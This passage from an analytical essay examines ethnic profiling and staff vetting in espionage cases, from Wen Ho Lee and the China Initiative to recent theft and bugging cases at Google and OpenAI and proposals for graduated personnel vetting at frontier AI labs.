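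Doctors also use imperfect tests to screen for rare conditions, but they usually have a more accurate test for the patients the first one flags. The polygraph has no such follow-up, so the National Research Council committee advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The committee accepted that people who believe in the polygraph may confess or behave better, but it worried more about officials who believe in it and relax other precautions when someone passes. The Department of Energy had nearly done this in February 1999, when it arranged Lee's return to X Division.

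The study also found some evidence that truthful people may react to the test as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. If so, choosing whom to test by ancestry could make the polygraph less reliable for the people chosen.

In October 2006 the department stopped screening people without a specific cause, such as signs of an unreported foreign relationship, an assignment that required a test, or selection for a random counterintelligence evaluation. The number of employees subject to testing fell to between 2,000 and 2,500.

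### What ancestry adds to a screen

People who want investigators to consider ancestry can object that the base rate of spying may differ between groups. If China prefers to recruit ethnic Chinese, as the FBI believed, a scientist of Chinese descent is more likely to be a Chinese spy than a colleague of other descent. Nobody knows the numbers needed to calculate how much more likely, but assumed numbers can show roughly how much knowing a scientist's ancestry would help identify a spy.

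Suppose that a group makes up a share *s* of the staff, and that its members are *r* times as likely as other employees to be spies. If the base rate for the whole staff is *p*, the chance for a member of the group is:

*p* × *r* / (*sr* + 1 − *s*)

The denominator is needed because the group is part of the staff, so its higher rate has already raised the average. If the group makes up 40 per cent of the staff (*s* = 0.4) and its members are ten times as likely as other employees to be spies (*r* = 10), a member's chance of being a spy is only about 2.2 times the base rate. Among 10,000 employees with ten spies, the group's 4,000 members would include about 8.7 spies and more than 3,990 innocent people. The other 1.3 spies, or 13 per cent of the total, would be outside the group.

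A larger *r* makes little difference. Even if every spy belonged to the group, a member's chance of being a spy would be only 2.5 times the base rate, because the group is two-fifths of the staff. Ancestry is more informative when the group is small, but investigating only that group then misses more spies. With *s* at 0.05 and *r* still at 10, a member's chance is 6.9 times the base rate, and about 66 per cent of the spies are outside the group.

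Profiling would be somewhat more efficient if these assumptions held. Giving the strict polygraph only to the 4,000 members of the ethnic group would catch about seven spies and flag about 640 innocent people, or roughly 90 for each spy instead of 200. But all of those innocent people would belong to that group, and a foreign service that noticed the policy could recruit among the 6,000 untested employees. Conduct can be far more informative than ethnicity. If half of all spies but only one in a hundred loyal employees showed some warning sign, an employee who showed it would have about a one in 21 chance of being a spy, up from one in 1,000. The laboratory's computers had twice flagged Lee's file transfers, which is evidence of this kind.

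The weakest assumption is the value of *r*. Any estimate based on prosecutions has to account for where investigators looked, because that affects which spies they found.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage that benefited China. Reporters at MIT Technology Review compiled a database of 77 cases in 2021. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate is a share of everyone charged, including people awaiting trial and people in China whom American courts could not reach, so it understates how often prosecutors won completed cases. Yu (2024), in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*, counted 148 individual defendants.

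Many of the cases against academics concerned "research integrity", usually a failure to report links with a Chinese institution when applying for a federal grant, and did not allege spying. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2022) reports that the government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen. One was Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology accused of wire fraud, making a false statement and not reporting a foreign bank account. A court dismissed all the charges in January 2022.

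Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee and a Canadian citizen, was the first defendant in the programme to go to trial. FBI agents began investigating him in 2018 on suspicion of economic espionage and of secretly joining a Chinese talent-recruitment scheme. Axios' *Chinese researcher accused of spying under China Initiative acquitted of charges* (2021) reported that agents watched him and his family for nearly two years and told his employers that he had ties to the Chinese military, but could not confirm any spying. Prosecutors instead charged him with defrauding NASA by concealing a part-time job at the Beijing University of Technology. Congress had barred NASA from funding collaboration with China.

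The jury deadlocked in June 2021, and Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu in September. *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative* (Thomas, 2021) sets out the judge's reasons. Hu had told his contacts at a NASA laboratory about his Chinese collaborations, and staff there and at the university had deleted the references from his application. The university's disclosure form listed payments above $10,000 as an example of what to report, so he could have thought that smaller sums did not count. NASA had also received the research it paid for. The agent in charge admitted that he knew little about how grants or university conflict-of-interest rules worked.

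As with Lee, investigators first suspected Hu of espionage, but prosecutors ended up charging him with something else. Lee had taken weapons files, whereas prosecutors did not show that Hu's conduct was a crime. Hu had lost his job by the time he was acquitted, but he returned to the university in 2022.

### Outcomes under the Economic Espionage Act

Individual failures like these do not prove a pattern. The lawyer Andrew Kim looked for one in prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, a 1996 law against stealing trade secrets. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) covers 190 cases and 276 defendants from 1996 to 2020. Kim produced the study with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation. Court records seldom give a defendant's race, so he inferred it from names. He presumed defendants were American citizens unless an indictment or press release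 identified them as foreign.

| | Western names | Chinese names |
|---|---|---|
| Not convicted, or convicted only of false statements or similar offences | 11% | 25% |
| Average sentence after conviction | 12 months | 27 months |
| Refused bail | 1.6% | 8.2% |
| Justice Department issued a press release | 51% | 83% |

People of Chinese descent made up 16 per cent of defendants before 2009 and a majority afterwards. Among defendants of Asian descent whom Kim presumed to be American citizens, the share in the first row of the table rose to a third.

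Kim calls these defendants possibly innocent or falsely accused, which is stronger than the data allow. Prosecutors drop charges for many reasons, and a case that depends on events in China may be harder to prove. He also could not control for how serious the thefts were, so the longer sentences may partly reflect more valuable secrets. The gap in convictions is still his most informative result. If more people of Chinese descent were charged only because more of them stole secrets, there would be no obvious reason for the cases against them to fail more than twice as often. Weaker evidence at the time of charging would explain the gap. His earlier study, *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (Kim, 2018), suggested two reasons why prosecutors might charge such suspects too soon. They may read ambiguous evidence as proof when it fits an image they already have, or they may fear that the suspect will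 flee. The later data give little support to the fear of flight, since only one of the 249 defendants released on bail absconded.

The same figures show that real thefts took place, as 70 per cent of defendants whose cases had finished were convicted of stealing trade secrets. Of all defendants, 46 per cent were accused of acting for someone in China and 42 per cent of acting for an American person or company. Universities and government research institutions, the sector in which the China Initiative pursued academics, had the fewest alleged thefts, with only 3 per cent of the cases.

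### Fear among scientists

Xie and colleagues studied how the programme affected people who had not been charged. Between late 2021 and early 2022, they surveyed about 1,300 tenured or tenure-track scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now avoided applying for them. The most worried scientists were probably the most willing to answer, and some who thought about leaving may have stayed. The researchers also traced the affiliations on more than two million papers and found a steady rise in Chinese-born scientists moving back to China, though better pay there and the pandemic could explain some of it.

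The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began investigating unreported foreign ties among its grantees in 2018. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences after the investigations began. In interviews with twelve scientists, about half of them of Chinese heritage, most said they were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Some officials may have wanted this effect. Andrew Lelling, a federal prosecutor who helped steer the China Initiative, said of the NIH's letters that "you want a little bit of fear out there".

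### Proven spies and the officials' defence

The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022 without conceding that its prosecutors had been biased. Olsen (2022), the head of the National Security Division, announced the decision in *Countering Nation-State Threats*. He said that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's work, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a "harmful perception" of a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China. He promised closer supervision of cases against academics. He also said that China's government "stands apart" as a threat, and cited four recent espionage prosecutions in which it had sought American secrets.

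The longest list of cases compiled outside government is the *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. It has 152 incidents, 74 per cent of them from 2010 onwards, but CSIS warns that officials also became more willing to name China during those years. The list includes hacking, which staff vetting would not prevent. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, describes an "elaborate espionage ecosystem" in which China combines hacking with theft by insiders and technology transfer disguised as collaboration.

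This evidence makes the threat hard to dismiss as a panic, but it does not show who poses it. A screen for Chinese ancestry would not have flagged Kevin Mallory, Ron Hansen or John Reece Roth. Mallory and Hansen were former American intelligence officers caught in China espionage cases. Hansen had taken thousands of dollars from Chinese agents over several years before the FBI caught him, according to Defense One's *China's Spies Are on the Offensive. Can the US Fend Them Off?* (2019). Roth, an American-born professor at Hu's university, illegally exported data on plasma technology for military drones, according to the Cato Institute.

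### Renewed investigations, 2024 to 2026

The NIH investigations continued after the China Initiative ended. *The US Government Has a Track Record of Falsely Accusing People* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they affected nearly 250 scientists and that the agency temporarily barred more than a fifth of them from applying for new grants. One of the affected scientists was Jane Ying Wu, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University in Illinois, who died by suicide in 2024. Nobody had charged her with a crime, and the NIH cleared her after her death. Her family has sued Northwestern, alleging that its handling of the inquiry led to her suicide, and more than 1,000 scientists have signed a letter demanding that the university account for its conduct. Whatever a court decides about the cause of her death, her case shows that a funder and an employer can end a scientist's career without the evidence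 a prosecutor would need.

*Pandora's Box* records that in 2024 the NIH's director acknowledged that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers. By June 2026 the defence lawyer Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, was describing "China Initiative 2.0". He told a panel that he had seen a large rise in investigations of researchers with links to China, including home searches and stops at the border (Seth, 2026, *'China Initiative 2.0'*). Most of the investigations had not led to charges. Fisher's account is an impression from his own caseload, and there is no public count to compare it with.

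The Pentagon is also changing how it checks the academics it funds. Sternstein (2026) reported in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* that computers would do the first screening, a change announced after the Pentagon's inspector general found two people overseeing 27,000 research awards. Two people cannot do that job, but if software wrongly flagged even 1 per cent of those awards, the same small office would have about 270 false alarms to resolve. David Cattler, who until 2025 ran the agency that vets people for clearances, said such tools should support human analysts, who can judge context and intent.

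Some Republican senators want to replace individual checks with a ban. In March 2025 Mike Lee and Tom Cotton introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act to restrict Chinese nationals' access to the Energy Department's laboratories. In January 2026 Cotton and ten colleagues asked the department to bar Chinese nationals from every laboratory site, including those doing unclassified work. According to The Washington Times (2026), they argued that Chinese scientists could compromise the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's AI research programme, and that there were too many for counterintelligence staff to vet properly.

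Lee and Cotton wrote again in June. *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026) gives the department's figures for the 2025 fiscal year: about 2,100 Chinese nationals in formal employment, 1,300 on long research assignments and 1,900 on short visits. Lee's office blames Democrats on the Senate energy committee for blocking the bill.

The senators' best argument is based on nationality rather than ancestry. They point out that China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese citizens to help its intelligence services on demand, wherever they live. Americans of Chinese descent have no such obligation, and a ban on Chinese nationals would not have applied to Wen Ho Lee, an American citizen. The senators' figures are for people with access, not thefts. In the June letter, they ask the department whether any of these scientists can reach export-controlled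 technology, which would matter most.

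## Vetting staff at AI labs, 2024 to 2026

The government owns the national laboratories, but frontier AI labs are private companies that mostly decide for themselves whom to trust. Their secrets are also easier to use once stolen. A country that obtained Lee's tapes would still have had to build a bomb, whereas anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on suitable computers. Employees who leave also take with them knowledge of training methods that could help a rival build a comparable model.

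In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of preparation and up to $1 billion, who could hack a lab from outside or recruit somebody inside it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. They list vetting designed for sensitive AI work among the field's priorities, but not among the ten most important, which include sharing information about incidents and protecting weights with special hardware. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that has a commercial interest in several of its recommendations, so the exact ranking deserves some caution.

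### Warnings about insiders

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the labs guarded their secrets little better than ordinary technology start-ups, and called for strict vetting and security clearances. In April 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI published a report that raised the question of Chinese nationals working in frontier AI research.

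On 29 April 2026, the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to the heads of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* reported that the senators were concerned about insiders as well as hackers. The senators asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employed, how many of them had access to model weights, and whether it barred them from any roles. They also asked how it vetted and monitored staff with privileged access, and whether it would report a theft to the government.

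*Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes the full letter, which relies on an unnamed April 2025 report, probably Gladstone's. According to the senators, the report found that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of policy, and that people with family or money in mainland China are especially open to pressure. The senators asked about nationality, but this part of their argument was about ancestry and family. Lee, a US citizen, would not have appeared in their counts of Chinese nationals, but the FBI used almost the same claim about Chinese recruitment to get a warrant to search his house.

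Congress heard similar warnings that summer. On 25 June David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House Select Committee on China that Beijing combined hacking, spies, academic collaboration and investment to steal technology. John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). In July former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese theft (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

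### Linwei Ding

The senators' main example was Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the supercomputing systems that train its AI models. Starting in the spring of 2022, he copied text from internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, taken over roughly a year, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The documents described chips, networking and the software that links thousands of chips. Meanwhile, a Chinese company offered him the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*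 (2026).

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The prosecutors' evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards, after he had finished uploading the files in spring 2023. They argued that he had formed the plan as early as May 2022.

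District Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that argument on 20 August and acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reported that the seven theft convictions stand.

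On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release, a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). By October Ding was appealing his conviction and the State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

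Ding's case proves that the insider threat at AI companies is real. It also repeats a problem from Lee's prosecution, in which the government charged that a man who had taken files intended to help a foreign country. Lee's plea meant that no court ever decided whether the evidence supported that charge, but in Ding's case Judge Chhabria found the evidence insufficient. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over another country. It also reports that in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

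### A recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company. Cameras had recorded him about six times in September near the room, which he was not authorized to use. OpenAI then put a camera inside, which filmed him checking behind the television. He had also looked up meeting rooms and calendars with a workplace software tool. The company dismissed him, and FBI agents arrested him on 9 October.

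Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, but not with spying for Saudi Arabia or stealing trade secrets. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. He pleaded not guilty in November, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释*, 2026).

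Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported. Tse's grounds were that the Saudi government had offered to pay a possibly unlimited share of the bail and had bought one-way tickets home for Alfozan's wife and child. On 24 November he changed his mind and allowed release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. In the motion Tse granted, the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" for the theory that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or the speculation that he was a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

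Prosecutors asked the next day for his return to custody, and the court set a hearing for 3 December. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports their allegations, which a jury has yet to hear. Prosecutors say investigators found dozens of recordings, with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. They also cite messages he exchanged with a member of the Saudi royal family about the kingdom's AI plans, including one in which the royal told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. If true, the allegations amount to a serious breach of trust, but an engineer might discuss his country's AI industry with an official for many reasons.

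### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, even in conversation, American export law treats the release as an export to that person's country of nationality. This is called a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have worked under this rule for decades.

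On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everybody, and its own foreign-person employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. Khawam and Schnabel's Just Security article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recounts the episode and warns that the government could do the same with another lab's next model. It also cites a press report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, until the industry objected.

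The letter applied to a British engineer on a work visa as much as to a Chinese one, and it did not require anyone to have done anything suspicious. Rules based on nationality, immigration status and ancestry cover different people, as a few examples show:

| Employee | Ban on Chinese nationals | Foreign-person rule | Suspicion based on Chinese ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen Ho Lee, a US citizen born in Taiwan | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
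| Chinese citizen with US permanent residence | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| French citizen of French descent on a work visa | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

A week before the letter, the administration had directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, to work with willing AI companies to secure their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Only the government knows whether an applicant's name has come up in an intelligence report, so a lab can't find this out by checking a résumé and calling referees.

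### Vetting by access

Khawam and Schnabel want labs to adopt technology control plans, the written procedures that exporters already use to decide who may see controlled technology. A plan covers physical and computer security, staff screening, training and self-checks. Khawam and Schnabel also want AI labs' plans to include an unusual measure, logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. A model can generate controlled information that no file contains, for example during a test of whether it can help build a weapon, so logging who opened a file, as a defence contractor can, would not be enough.

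Their scheme is a form of graduated vetting, in which checks grow deeper with the harm a person's access could do:

| Access | Check |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Immigration status, and a search of government restriction lists |
| Querying unreleased models, or testing models for dangerous weapons or hacking knowledge | A review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
| Moving raw model weights or disabling safeguards | More rigorous scrutiny, drawing on the government's guidelines for security clearances |

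The contacts review comes from the rules on arms exports. It covers regular travel to the countries concerned, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion. For the most sensitive jobs, the clearance guidelines add foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. Employees would answer a detailed questionnaire, and the checks would continue after hiring.

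The SL5 Standard, still a draft, goes further. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, which is meant to withstand the most capable governments. Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five sensitivity levels according to their access to the most important models and infrastructure. At the lowest level, employees undergo baseline checks and sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. At the top two levels, vetters interview employees and their referees and verify what they say. Monitoring intensifies with each level, and at higher levels the obligations include restrictions after employees leave. Only people at the fifth level may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and even they must work in pairs. Two people must also approve critical operations on a protected model.

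The draft describes these levels as the strongest imitation of government clearances a private company can manage, but leaves open whether they are strong enough. Private vetters lack access to what intelligence agencies know, and state law also limits them. In California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, an employer that orders an investigative report on someone from an outside firm must tell that person the nature and scope of the inquiry and get their written permission. The person may also ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

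Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. They also suggest that Congress override the California procedures for a narrow set of jobs. Their solution would protect intelligence sources, but the candidate would lose the chance to correct a mistake, and the lab would have no way to find one.

### The dispute over nationality limits

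Supporters of nationality limits have a reasonable objection to relying on individual checks. Vetting can establish that a researcher has been honest so far, but it cannot prevent Chinese officials from threatening the researcher's parents later. China's legal power over its citizens, which Republican senators also cite in the dispute over the national laboratories, adds to that worry. The damage from one theft could be permanent, since a lab cannot recall copied weights. And if private vetting is as weak as the SL5 draft warns it could be, a simple nationality rule would avoid depending on it.

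But employees can be coerced through threats to their relatives whatever passport they hold. An American citizen with parents in Shanghai may be easier to coerce than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California. If coercion is the reason for the limit, family ties are the relevant fact, and a rule about family ties would apply to many Chinese Americans. Supporters who want to keep ancestry out of vetting therefore have to accept a rule that misses some of the people they worry about.

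The other objection is the loss of talent. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. In another survey, 38 per cent of authors at leading AI conferences had taken their first degrees in China. Among China-educated researchers in the field, 72 per cent worked at American institutions. These figures describe researchers in general rather than the labs' staff, but a lab that excluded all Chinese nationals would probably lose many good people, and China is recruiting them.

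The two sides are closer on the most sensitive jobs. The senators asked whether companies close particular roles to Chinese nationals, a much narrower restriction than barring them from frontier models. Khawam and Schnabel, who oppose a general bar, accept that labs may have to keep Chinese nationals away from some weapons-related tests, because the government's policy is to deny them licences for military technical data. Other controlled work may need a licence for each employee, who must stay away from it while the application is pending. The remaining dispute is mostly about how many jobs should carry such limits. The case for a limit is much stronger for the handful of people who can move model weights than for the thousands of other employees.

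### How Lee would have fared

A foreign-person rule would not have covered Lee, who was a U.S. citizen with a valid Q clearance when he copied the files. A lab that reserved its closest checks for foreign employees would leave the same gap.

A review of contacts and conduct would have covered Lee if the lab had applied it to citizens, but it might also have raised some of the same suspicions about him. The government used his two official trips to Beijing and his family's holidays in China as part of its argument for surveillance. Contact with Chinese nationals is an even poorer guide to risk at an AI lab, where a researcher born in China may call his mother every week. If reviewers count such contacts against people, they will flag a large share of Chinese-born staff and learn little about any of them.

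An employee who hides a single meeting with an official gives a reviewer more reason for concern than one who discloses a dozen relatives in Beijing. Lee kept quiet for years about some of his meetings with Chinese weapons scientists. Reviewers would also need to ask everyone with the same access the same questions. Otherwise they could not tell whether one person's answers were unusual. A Justice Department lawyer raised this objection in 1997 to the request to put Lee under surveillance.

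Giving labs only a recommendation, as proposed, could repeat a problem from the Energy Department's inquiry. Officials cut the warnings from the report they sent to the FBI, but the FBI still had a document that someone could eventually read critically. A lab that received only one line advising it to refuse access would have nothing to examine. An independent reviewer allowed to read the secret file could reduce this risk, even if the employee never saw the file.

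Lee also had his case heard by a judge, and his lawyers could cross-examine the FBI agent whose false testimony had helped keep him in jail. Government investigators and senators later published long accounts of what had gone wrong. An AI researcher who loses access to a model may get no hearing, and if the lab quietly moves him to other work, colleagues may never learn why. Criminal defendants have more protection, as both recent cases show. Chhabria let Ding remain free even after the jury convicted him, because he was neither dangerous nor likely to flee, and Tse reconsidered Alfozan's detention within six weeks. But the courts protect people much better from wrongful imprisonment than from wrongful dismissal, and Lee lost his job nine months before he was indicted.

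Access logs might have stopped Lee's copying years earlier, but only if somebody had acted on them, and the first alert about his transfers took years to reach the FBI. Ding copied Google's documents for about a year. Controls that block a transfer do not require anyone to notice an alert or judge an employee's loyalty. A rule requiring a second person's approval could have kept Lee from copying the files at a colleague's tape drive. The SL5 draft adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which would work well against the theft of a very large model but poorly against the theft of small files like the documents Ding took.

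AI labs may find it hardest to avoid repeating the way the Lee case began. Officials saw rapid progress in Chinese warheads, overstated what China had stolen, and looked for the thief at one laboratory. Chinese AI companies are also making rapid progress, and American officials already accuse China of "industrial-scale" efforts to extract AI capabilities. If a Chinese model matches an American one sooner than expected, its makers may have bribed an employee, hacked the lab, trained their model on the American model's answers, or found the same method themselves. Investigators would need to work out which had happened before they drew up a list of suspects among the lab's employees.
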